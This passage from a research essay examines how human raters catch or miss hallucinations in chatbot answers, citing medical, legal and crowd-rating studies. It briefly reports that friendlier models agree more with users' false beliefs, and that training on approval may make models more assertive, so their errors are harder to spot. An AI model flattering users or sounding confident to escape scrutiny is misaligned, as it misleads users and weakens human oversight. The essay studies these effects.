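3. Check it, from memory or in a source.
4. Decide whether it matters.
5. Choose a label under the project's instructions.

Subject knowledge probably has its biggest effect on whether a rater doubts a statement. A pharmacologist doubts the sentence calling tazobactam a sedative because it conflicts with what they know, whereas a layperson has no reason to question it. Knowledge also helps with checking. In *MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024), medical experts said they identified hallucinations by combining what they already knew with trusted references such as the NHS website and UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. A layperson can use the NHS website too,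 but has to know which of an answer's many details to look up.

At the fourth step, knowledge can make a rater stricter or more lenient. A doctor can see that the tazobactam error might lead a colleague to avoid a combination that is usually unproblematic. The same doctor might accept a slightly wrong figure because it would not harm any patient. Noticing a claim in a long answer depends more on attention than on knowledge, and choosing the label depends on the instructions.

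A rater records an error only if they notice the false claim, doubt it and confirm that it is false, so the probabilities of the three steps multiply. Suppose a layperson notices 80% of the false claims in an answer, doubts 30% of those and confirms the error in 80% of the claims they doubt. Their sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 19%. An expert who doubts 90% of the false claims they notice, but otherwise matches the layperson, has a sensitivity of about 58%. If that expert skims the answer and notices only 20% of the false claims, their sensitivity falls to about 14%, below the layperson's.

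### What laypeople miss and what they wrongly flag

Agarwal and colleagues compared how well experts and laypeople detected hallucinations in answers to health questions. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, usually with instructions to include a hallucination, and about three-quarters of the answers in the dataset contained one. Thirty experts, who had at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, judged 500 of the answers, and so did 30 laypeople. The experts scored 0.70 and the laypeople 0.57 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on hallucinated and correct answers.

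Laypeople seem to be less accurate than experts mostly because they miss more false answers. More than half of the dataset's questions came from HealthQA, a set written by medical experts. Experts judged the answers to these questions correctly 81% of the time, and laypeople 67%. Together with the paper's other scores, these figures imply that experts flagged roughly 78% of the hallucinated answers and laypeople 59%, while both groups accepted about 90% of the correct ones.

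Expertise helped less on LiveQA, a set of longer questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Experts were right 59% of the time and laypeople 51%, but a rater who flagged every answer would have been right about 71% of the time. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper reports a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the dataset's labels. That would require agreement above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' 59% accuracy.

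Laypeople also accept poor answers when nobody has asked them to look for errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people medical answers from doctors and from a language model without identifying the source. Participants found the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Four physicians had judged the accuracy of the model's answers, but the low-accuracy category included some that most of them had rated "maybe" accurate, so those answers may not all have contained a definite error for a layperson to miss.

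Someone without medical training can also make the opposite mistake and flag a true claim that sounds wrong to them. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 lay users judged medical advice from a chatbot. When shown inaccurate advice about chest pain, 27% thought it was accurate, 42% thought it wasn't and the rest were neutral. But 30% rejected accurate advice about a child with a high fever. An overall error rate can hide such mistakes, because a rater who misses five false claims and flags five true ones gets ten labels wrong but still reports the correct number of errors.

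Studies that include both experts and laypeople don't always give them the same task. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople read the same answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians flagged hallucinated facts, while the laypeople rated how understandable, trustworthy and easy to act on the answers were, so the results can't show how many of the errors a layperson would have found.

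### Omissions, and errors that experts overlook

An omission can be harder to find than a false statement because the rater has to know what should have been there. Similarly, to recognize outdated advice, the rater has to know that the guideline has changed, since the advice may accurately describe the old version.

The three doctors in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues had 1, 4 and 23 years of experience. They rated answers to the same queries from ChatGPT and from a hospital's drug information service. The most experienced doctor flagged factual errors in 12 of the 70 human answers, while the other two flagged four and five. The doctors' comments show that some of these "errors" were omissions. One answer, for example, didn't mention that moxonidine, a blood-pressure drug, can cause depression.

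The number of flagged answers did not rise steadily with experience. The doctor with 23 years of experience flagged errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, the doctor with 4 years in 23 and the doctor with 1 year in 32. With one doctor at each level and no reference labels, nobody can tell whether the doctors who flagged more answers were better at detecting errors or stricter. All three doctors also recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time, which may have made them more suspicious.

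In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used raters with about as much expertise as possible by having scientists judge answers about their own papers. Two scientists first asked 68 questions about their papers and wrote feedback on the answers. The team sorted the errors into a schema, then tested and extended it with ten more scientists. The final version has 20 error patterns in seven categories.

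| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Wrong symbols in an otherwise accurate account of an equation |
| Hallucination | "BVI noise" expanded as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" |
| Incomplete answer | Four microphone measurements listed without the test conditions needed to interpret them |
| Question interpretation | The properties of diffractive optics, in reply to a question about how they are made |
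| Synthesis | A technique from one paper attributed to an experiment in another |
| Formatting | References to points A and B with no definition of either |
| System failure | A statement that the paper has no numerical results, when they are in a table on page 8 |

The answers came from a system built on Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, so the schema is more useful as a list of what experts look for than as a guide to how often current systems fail.

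In the first phase, the scientists and a developer of language models each wrote short codes describing the errors. Of the 49 codes, 20 came from both, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. One answer about testing a microphone array left out the main initial test. The scientist recorded both a chronological error and an incomplete answer, but the developer recorded only missing detail. This comparison favors the developer, who worked from the scientists' written feedback and so already knew that something was missing.

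The ten scientists in the second phase commented freely on the answers and then went through them with a checklist of 34 questions. Without the checklist, all ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers, and eight noticed answers that missed the main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or page numbers, but eight did with the checklist. Reading the answers a second time may account for some of the rise, but the scientists had been comparing the answers with their own papers from the start. They had the knowledge to find these errors, but most hadn't thought to doubt the references.

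### First-pass raters, adjudicators and a model judge

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Joe Cecil and Marjorie Freedman examine what people miss on a first reading. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. For 140 of the answers, they prompted the chatbot to insert a factual error. They divided the answers at line breaks into 4,377 passages.

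Each of the 20 first-pass raters judged an answer as a whole and then went through it passage by passage. The AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, but the medical professionals could rely on what they knew. The main analysis covers 1,741 passages that at least two people read and that all their readers agreed contained a claim. Raters gave the same label to 1,339 of these, nearly always because they all saw nothing wrong, and unanimously flagged only six.

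GPT-5 then read the passages as a model judge. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 passages to adjudication, including 402 that the first-pass raters had disagreed on and 389 that only the model judge had flagged. Most of the other 43 came from answers with planted errors that everyone had missed.

A group of 21 general practitioners (GPs) and a group of 156 fact-checkers each adjudicated all 834 passages. The GPs answered from their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence. Both groups saw comments explaining why an earlier rater or the model judge had flagged the passage. The GPs labelled 692 passages as errors and the fact-checkers labelled 596. In the table, precision is the share of flags that the reference labels confirm.

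| Reference labels | First-pass rater: precision | First-pass rater: sensitivity | Model judge: precision | Model judge: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels only | – | – | 2% | 83% |
| With GP adjudication | 87% | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checker adjudication | 75% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

An individual first-pass rater found only about a fifth of the errors. When first-pass raters disagreed with the adjudicators, they had usually passed something that the adjudicator flagged. This happened in 70% of the comparisons between a first-pass rater and a GP, while the reverse happened in 3%. For comparisons with the fact-checkers, the figures were 64% and 5%.

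This imbalance is partly due to how the passages were chosen. When only the model judge had flagged a passage, every first-pass rater had passed it, so the adjudicators could disagree with the raters only by finding an error. They could have agreed that there was no error, but they usually found one.

The model judge's precision rose from 2% to 90% without any change to its output. The unanimous first-pass labels recorded only six errors in 1,339 passages, so nearly every flag counted as a false alarm, even if it was correct. A developer with only those labels would probably have discarded a tool that was usually right. The higher figures somewhat favour the model judge, because its flags helped to decide which passages the adjudicators saw. New runs of GPT-5 had 82% precision and 67% sensitivity against the GPs' labels, though nobody adjudicated the additional flags from these runs.

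### A disputed answer about Rocky Mountain spotted fever

One question in MDHJudgments was whether Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne bacterial infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The chatbot replied that it can, even after the infection clears, and called this a known complication that not everyone experiences. A first-pass rater flagged the passage, commenting that the disease "is not known to cause long-term fatigue in teenagers".

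The fact-checker needed to research the claim before judging it. They searched the websites of major hospitals and cited a Johns Hopkins page that lists nerve damage, hearing loss and partial paralysis among the complications, but not lasting fatigue or dizziness. They concluded that the chatbot had fabricated the claim. The GP saw no error before or after reading the fact-checker's comment. The GP explained that lasting fatigue or dizziness can be a complication for some people, and that the chatbot mentioned teenagers only because the question did.

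Everyone noticed the claim, but the GP had no reason to doubt it and the fact-checker didn't know enough to judge it. The fact-checker's search was reasonable, but a complication's absence from a short list is weak evidence that it doesn't occur. The GP cited no source. If the GP is right, the first-pass rater flagged a true but unfamiliar claim, and the fact-checker wrongly confirmed it as an error. The fact-checkers currently label the passage an error, while the GPs label it correct.

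GPs also missed errors. Another chatbot answer said that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can lead to greasy stools, and the GP initially accepted it. The model judge had commented that ulcerative colitis typically doesn't have this effect because it is limited to the colon. After reading the comment, the GP labelled the passage a major error and wrote, "I was initially wrong", explaining that ulcerative colitis occurs far below the part of the gut where absorption takes place. The GP evidently already knew this but hadn't used it to question the claim.

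In a third case, the GP's knowledge may have been wrong. The chatbot said that cystic fibrosis typically requires 200–300% of normal calorie intake. The fact-checker found a children's hospital document stating that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than others. The GP defended the chatbot's figure, writing that many children need two or three times the usual intake. Cystic fibrosis is a specialist field, so a GP could easily misremember this. Both adjudicators still labelled the passage a major error because it contained other mistakes, so their labels don't show that they disagreed about calories.

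### Errors in a dataset that clinicians had already checked

Cecil and Freedman then looked for missed errors in an existing dataset, MedExpert. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes MedExpert as a set of 540 model-written answers to 108 questions that practising clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had also marked the errors in the answers.

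The re-check covered 124 passages on which GPT-5 and the original labels disagreed. In 65 of them, GPT-5 had flagged an error that the clinicians had not marked, and medical adjudicators upheld 51 of these flags (78%). Two of the upheld flags were in an answer about amniocentesis, in which a clinician takes fluid from the womb with a needle through the abdomen. The answer said that patients usually lie with their feet in stirrups, which the adjudicator called a minor error. It also said that mild bleeding afterwards is normal. The adjudicator called this a major error, agreeing with GPT-5's assessment that bleeding should not be considered normal.

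In the other 59 passages, the clinicians had marked an error that GPT-5 had not flagged. Adjudicators upheld only 32 of these (54%), so they were not approving flags automatically. For example, they rejected a complaint that an answer about the 20-week pregnancy scan did not say the scan can miss abnormalities.

The re-check included only disputed passages, so neither percentage is an error rate for MedExpert. The adjudicators also used a broader definition of an error than the original clinicians, who focused on potential harm to patients. A clinician applying the original, narrower definition could have noticed the stirrups and deliberately left them unmarked. That explanation is less plausible for the advice about bleeding.

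### How much of the difference is expertise

If the low sensitivity in MDHJudgments were mainly due to missing medical knowledge, the medical professionals should have done best. The table shows each group's results, with the GPs' adjudication as the reference.

| First-pass raters | Passages rated | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 AI researchers | 744 | 37% (29–44%) | 90% |
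| 6 students | 1,695 | 22% (19–26%) | 89% |
| 8 medical professionals | 1,514 | 12% (9–14%) | 80% |

The order is the same with the fact-checkers' labels, at 35%, 23% and 11%. The groups read different passages, which weren't randomly assigned, so the gaps between groups may be misleading. Still, even the AI researchers missed more than 60% of the errors. A smaller share of the medical professionals' flags were confirmed as errors, so they weren't just being more selective.

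Cecil and Freedman suggest that the medical professionals may have relied more on background knowledge, while the other two groups had to find a source. This is plausible, because reading a source can raise doubts that relying on memory does not. It would also help explain why expertise was an advantage in *MedHalu*, where the experts knew they were looking for hallucinations and most of the answers contained one. The first-pass raters in MDHJudgments were looking for rarer errors in long answers, under guidelines to expect most passages to be accurate.

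First-pass raters and adjudicators also had different instructions. A first-pass rater could mark a passage correct if it was accurate enough to share with the patient, and did not have to verify citations. The adjudicators counted even minor inaccuracies as errors, and the GPs' instructions listed non-existent publications as an example. In 21% of the passages that the GPs labelled as errors, they classed at least one earlier comment as being about a citation. First-pass raters were therefore allowed to pass some of the errors they were later found to have missed. Medical professionals may have passed more of these because they were more confident about which inaccuracies were harmless. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 35% of the GPs' initial verdicts were of a major error.

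The GPs who adjudicated also saw the earlier comments, but only after giving an initial verdict. They then reconsidered any passage that they had passed or felt unable to judge, and were asked to assume that the comments were correct. The share of verdicts recording an error rose from 65% to 85%. The GPs had initially wanted to do more research in 12% of cases, and they ended up labelling all but two of those passages as errors. When the fact-checkers wanted to do research, they did it, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they found evidence that the passage was correct. The comments therefore probably led the GPs to label some correct passages as errors.

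But the comments can't account for most of the missed errors. Even if the GPs were wrong about every error they added after reading them, and the first-pass raters had flagged none of these passages, sensitivity would rise only from 21% to roughly 27%. The initial verdicts weren't entirely independent, since the GPs knew that earlier reviewers had raised concerns and could go back and change their answers. On the other hand, nobody adjudicated the many passages that all the raters and the model judge had passed, and any errors there would make the true sensitivity even lower.

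Raters also missed errors when they judged a whole answer at once. Most of the longer answers in MDHJudgments that received the highest accuracy rating contained at least one passage that later counted as an error. Short answers in which every passage was wrong were most often rated "fully accurate" overall.

Raters can miss many errors even when a task needs little outside knowledge. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-checked an existing dataset in which raters had labeled errors relative to a supplied text. The researchers used a language model to suggest errors the earlier raters might have missed, then reviewed each suggestion. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Since the evidence was in the supplied text, the earlier raters could presumably have found most of the added errors by reading more closely.

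An older experiment also found a large difference between "experts" and other raters on a task that needed no specialist knowledge. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared 377 crowd workers with 20 people they called experts, meaning that each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. GPT-4 had written 12 versions of the answers to 40 general questions, some of them with planted errors. One version recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a way to deal with stress. Raters chose the better of two answers or declared a tie, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. If two answers have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of answer A is:

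E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Wu and Aji calculated Elo ratings from crowd workers' and experts' comparisons of pairs of answers. The crowd workers' ratings were 1091 for correct answers of normal length and 1025 for answers with several major errors. These ratings imply that the correct answer would score 59% against the other, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The experts' ratings were 1162 and 892, which imply a score of 83%, but they are imprecise because the experts judged only 200 pairs. Even when asked about accuracy alone, however, crowd workers rated short correct answers (963) almost the same as short answers with several major errors (955).

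A person doesn't need a master's degree to find ten cups of coffee suspicious. The crowd workers may have read less carefully, even though the researchers made them wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how carefully people read than about what subject knowledge adds.

Sometimes self-declared experts do no better than other raters. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students with expertise in English, who were not native speakers, reached 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform had not made clear to the crowd workers that expertise in English meant training in linguistics.

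## How expectations, style and strictness change the verdict

A rater who accepts advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day probably knows enough to reject it. The answer's confident tone may have kept them from questioning it, or they may be reluctant to call anything wrong unless it is dangerous. Because of influences like these, two raters with the same knowledge and the same definition of a hallucination can disagree, and one rater can flag a mistake in one answer but pass the same mistake in another.

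### Confident answers get fewer flags

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters overlook more errors when a text sounds confident. Five language models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them under style instructions that the raters couldn't see. These included instructions to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple words, and to use complex, technical language.

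Crowd workers marked whether each text contained a factual error, among other faults, and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. A style instruction could also change how many errors the model actually made, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

| Style instruction | Texts with a factual error, crowd workers | Texts with a factual error, researchers | Crowd figure as a share of researchers' figure |
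|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowd workers found factual errors in assertive texts about a third as often as in cautious ones, whereas the researchers found them about twice as often in the assertive texts. A developer with only the crowd workers' labels would therefore have chosen the less accurate style.

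The researchers' percentages are consistent with errors in 14 of 57 assertive texts and 6 of 48 cautious ones, so the doubling could be due to chance. The gap between 24.6% and 2.2% is much too large to be due to chance. Some of that gap may arise because the researchers used the most common answer among each text's raters, which would drop an error that only one rater caught. The researchers also acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

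The cautious texts probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model told to be cautious replied that it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin in general terms. The same model, when told to be assertive, gave a recipe with quantities and cooking times, any of which could be wrong.

Complexity mattered less. The crowd workers flagged simple and complex texts at nearly the same rate. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex texts, but the difference was about four texts.

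### Errors that were visible on the page

Missing knowledge can't explain all of the crowd workers' errors, because they also overlooked repetition, which anyone can see by reading the text. They reported it in 1.2% of assertive texts, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For cautious texts, the figures were 2.3% and 4.2%. The numbers are small (10.5% is about six texts), but they suggest that a confident style not only discourages people from looking things up but also makes them read less critically.

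Raters also had little time. They earned £0.60 for checking two texts, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses and check each response for seven kinds of fault, so few could have verified many facts.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall opinion of a text, which then influences their answers to specific questions. In an earlier part of the study, they sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters reported more factual errors in these responses, even though being irrelevant to the prompt doesn't make a statement false and raters had been told to judge factual correctness regardless of the request.

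The researchers' explanation, that raters' overall opinion of a response affects their more specific judgments, also fits a second result. Raters said more often that the mismatched responses contradicted themselves, though a text about the wrong product is no more likely to do that. If the prompt is about a kettle and the response describes a lamp, a rater might read the description as a set of false claims about the kettle, but that would not explain why raters also reported more contradictions.

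Checking for specific errors can also influence a rater's overall verdict. Some raters gave an overall quality score after checking for a list of errors, while others never saw the list. The first group's scores were more closely related to nearly all of the listed errors. A project may therefore get a different overall verdict if raters complete a checklist first.

### Fluency, friendliness, length and references

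Fluency can make up for factual errors when people rate a whole answer. Radboud University's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises an experiment in which people rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. This comparison alone doesn't show whether they missed the errors or noticed them and gave credit for the writing. Asking raters about truth and style separately would help only in the second case.

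A conversational manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 participants thought they were testing a health assistant. The assistant always gave some incorrect information, but participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when the misinformation was as blatant as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

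Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage people to check. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could choose to click one, and the rest had neither. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, though those who clicked voluntarily may have been more suspicious to begin with. A general reminder that "the model may make mistakes" may therefore have little effect on raters unless they also have to check something.

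Results for politeness and warmth are less consistent. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports a Purdue University study of 517 programming questions, in which people tended to trust ChatGPT's answers because they were polite and well written, although 52% of the answers contained misinformation. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports the opposite effect of politeness in an experiment where people took a difficult quiz. The two results may be compatible, since a polite answer can be assertive or tentative. The answers in the Purdue study were also wordier than human ones, so politeness may not explain why people trusted them.

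Training a model to be warmer can also increase its real errors. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes experiments in which warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, such as giving medical advice. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's incorrect beliefs. A friendly model may therefore be less accurate than a blunt one even if raters flag it less often.

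Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem, but they reported more factual errors in both short and long responses than in medium-length ones. Long responses contain more claims that could be false, but that doesn't explain the result for short ones. Perhaps raters thought the short ones were poor answers and marked them down on every question, as they seem to have done with the mismatched responses.

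References may reassure a rater because they look like evidence, even if nobody opens them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that even scientists reading answers about their own papers mostly overlooked invented citation details at first. The evidence on references as a stylistic cue is weaker than the evidence on tone. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) analysed conversations in which US adults asked ChatGPT about climate claims. People found the responses more credible when the tone was positive and the content rich. Cues of authority were associated with slightly less extreme climate attitudes. Neither result shows whether a rater would accept more errors in an answer with ten references than in one with two.

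### What training on human approval rewards

Developers often use raters' judgements to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a model towards the kinds of answers raters score highly. If raters favour confident answers, training could produce models whose mistakes are harder for later raters to find.

Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence for each step in that argument. They first estimated how much each kind of fault lowered a response's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Training a model on such scores would therefore discourage refusals much more than factual errors. The small effect of factual errors may be partly due to mislabelling, because the error labels came from crowd workers, who seem to miss most of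 these errors. Many incorrect responses would then be labelled "correct", making the score difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

Assertiveness correlated with higher scores (0.68). This doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, since they may find good answers more persuasive. But raters flagged errors in only 2.2% of the assertive texts, compared with 7.1% of the cautious ones, so even a developer who penalised every flagged error would have rewarded the assertive style.

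Hosking and colleagues found evidence, which they call preliminary, that training on human approval makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received the same quality score. Command 52B, whose developer had used preference scores in a different way, was the least assertive for its quality. But the two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data, so the contrast could have other causes. A stronger test would compare one model before and after training on approval and measure how many of its known errors raters catch each time. Still, the result for Command suggests that a model can earn good scores without sounding certain.

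### What raters expect, and whom they imagine reading

A rater's opinion of an answer depends partly on what they believed before reading it. In Wang's study, differences between people were the main influence on how credible they found ChatGPT's responses. Those who accepted the scientific consensus on climate change, followed the subject, were younger or already knew ChatGPT tended to find the responses more credible. These are correlations from one politically divisive topic, and raters are less likely to hold strong beliefs about something like a kettle description. On medical or political questions, though, two groups of raters with different beliefs could report different error rates for the same answers.

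People also differ in whether they check at all. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people fact-checking tools while they searched for information with a chatbot. Some users always checked and others never did, and the decision depended on the user's characteristics. People were more likely to agree with the chatbot's incorrect answers when its tone was warm. If paid raters have similar habits, an instruction to "check facts where necessary" would mix labels from people who looked for evidence with labels from people who decided it wasn't necessary.

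Raters' habits can also change during a project. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models in three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria that the forms kept separate, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed but wrong answers. Fatigue is one possible reason, but the researchers deliberately changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the shift can't be attributed to density or fatigue alone. A project could repeat a few early items near the end to check whether raters have become less careful.

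Raters may also have different readers in mind. Hosking and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves, and to score each response by how happy they would be with it. One recipe for sloe gin listed "sloes (prune plums)". Sloes are the small, bitter fruit of the blackthorn, and prune plums are a different fruit. Two raters who both know what sloes are could still disagree about this mistake. One might ignore it because they imagine a reader who has already picked sloes, while the other would flag it because they imagine a reader who is writing a shopping list and will buy plums.

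Many rating instructions depend on who the reader is but don't describe that reader. First-pass raters in *Beyond Majority Vote* could pass a statement if it was accurate enough to share with the patient, but that standard is different for a frightened parent and for a nurse. The newspaper-correction test in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues at least gives every rater the same reader to imagine, though raters may think of different newspapers.

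Raters also have expectations about the word "hallucination" itself. *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Di Lodovico, 2025) studies how people understand nonsensical output from ChatGPT and discusses their responses in terms of uncanniness and fear. A person who associates the word with such obvious malfunctions may not think to apply it to a polished biography with the wrong year of birth, even though rating projects mostly want raters to find errors like that one. Having raters describe each claim without using the word would also avoid this problem.

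### Separating strictness from skill

Strictness is a rater's general tendency to mark items as wrong, and it is easy to confuse with skill at finding errors. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates them by assuming that every item arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. False items arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater flags an item when suspicion passes a threshold. Skill is the distance between the average suspicion for false items and for correct ones, and strictness depends on where the rater puts the threshold. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width, the usual measure of skill is:

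d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the values below it. In the invented example below, three raters judge the same 100 items, 10 of which are false.

| Rater | False items flagged (of 10) | Correct items flagged (of 90) | Reported error rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 7% | 2.0 |
| Strict | 8 | 11 | 19% | 2.0 |
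| More skilled | 8 | 2 | 10% | 2.9 |

The strict rater finds more errors than the lenient one but also flags more correct items. The two are equally good at telling false items from correct ones. Without the middle column, the strict rater would look as skilled as the third rater.

The results on tone are ambiguous in the same way. Confident wording might make errors harder to distinguish from correct statements, or it might make raters less suspicious of every statement and so more lenient overall. The crowd workers' total for cautious texts was closer to the researchers' count, but some of their flags may have been false alarms prompted by the hesitant wording.

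*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much raters can differ. The researchers needed to know which medical specialty should handle each diagnosis in a set of emergency cases. The hospital records didn't contain this information, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the specialties, and four clinicians each reviewed its choices for 200 of the cases. In the table, "acceptable" combines two middle grades, one for choices that were partially correct and one for choices that were reasonable but not the best.

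| Clinician | Cases | Correct | Acceptable | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 200 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 2 | First 200 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | Second 200 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 4 | Second 200 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Clinician 2 marked 9.15% of the specialties as incorrect, while the other three clinicians averaged 0.68%. Two of those three reviewed different cases, so the fairer comparison is with Clinician 1, who reviewed the same cases as Clinician 2 and marked nothing as incorrect.

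Gaber and colleagues conclude that Clinician 2 was more stringent. The percentages are compatible with that, but they don't show who was right. If Clinician 1 was right, all of Clinician 2's flags were false alarms. If Clinician 2 was right, Clinician 1 missed every error. The share of items that a rater flags depends on three unknown quantities:

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

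where p is the true share of errors. Suppose that Clinician 2 catches 90% of the errors. If 10% of the specialties are wrong, a flag rate of 9.15% implies a specificity of 99.8%, and nearly every flag is correct. If only 1% are wrong, the same flag rate implies a specificity of about 92%, and nine out of ten flags are false alarms.

Strictness is the more likely explanation because of how the scale was worded. The instructions defined "incorrect" as a specialty with no logical connection to the diagnosis, and an experienced colleague probably wouldn't have found every such choice acceptable. Clinician 2 may have used the label for poor choices as well as illogical ones. Different expectations about which specialty treats which condition could also have contributed, since the four clinicians worked in Rome, Munich and Chicago, and hospitals don't all send the same patients to the same departments.

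No clinician was the strictest on every part of the scale. Clinician 4 called only 69% of specialties correct, the lowest share of the four, but almost never used "incorrect". Clinician 3 reviewed the same cases and used "incorrect" just as rarely, but called 82% correct. Clinician 4 looks strictest if only "correct" counts as a pass, but Clinician 2 does if everything except "incorrect" passes. To learn which clinician was better at spotting wrong referrals, the researchers would have needed some diagnoses whose proper specialty was already known, including both right and wrong assignments.

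## Why experts disagree with one another

Scoring clinicians against known answers works only when experts agree on what the answers are. When two specialists reach opposite verdicts, one of them may be wrong, they may be following different rules, or the evidence may not yet favour either verdict.

### Six causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled knowledge | Whether antibiotics are a better first treatment than surgery for uncomplicated appendicitis | Further research, if the results are clear |
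| Different guidelines or jurisdictions | How long a landlord may hold a former tenant's deposit | Naming the place and date, then looking up the rule |
| Different views of scope | Whether advice about a fever must say when to go to hospital | A decision about what an answer has to cover |
| Different weight given to harm | Whether a citation to the wrong subsection matters | Evidence about what readers do, plus a decision about how much harm is acceptable |
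| Terminology | Whether two names refer to the same disease | A list of accepted synonyms |
| Plain slips | One rater misreads a dose | Looking again |

A rating project can resolve disagreements caused by slips or terminology, and most disputes about guidelines, by looking something up. Disagreements about unsettled knowledge also require more evidence, but usually only years of research can supply it. Experts can still disagree about scope and harm even when they all have all the facts.

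Lawyers can disagree about a model's errors even when the jurisdiction is fixed. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked language models to cite and summarise a law that applied to everyday problems in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Two lawyers on the team labelled the summaries. Every question named the city, yet kappa was only 0.66 on the 201 outputs that both lawyers labelled. A summary was "accurate" if it was right in all essential respects and a "minor hallucination" if it was right in most, so each lawyer had to decide what was essential. A reference that was off by one subsection, for example, counted as minor. How much weight such mistakes are given greatly affects the published rate, since 54% of the outputs contained a hallucination of some kind but only 36% contained a major one.

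### Medical studies with high and low agreement

Published figures for agreement between physicians range from nearly perfect to poor. Three studies show why quoting any one figure as "how well doctors agree" is misleading.

| Study | What the raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal cases | Whether a response invented details about the patient | Kappa 0.91 |
| Oral radiology | Whether a diagnosis matched the answer key | Kappa 0.90 |
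| Discharge notes | How good a note was on nine five-point scales | Alpha 0.33 |

In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models diagnosed 67 difficult gastrointestinal cases four times each, producing 1,876 responses. Two pairs of physicians independently compared every response with the patient's record and looked for invented symptoms, tests or medication. They disagreed on 81 responses, about 4%, and the team settled these by discussion.

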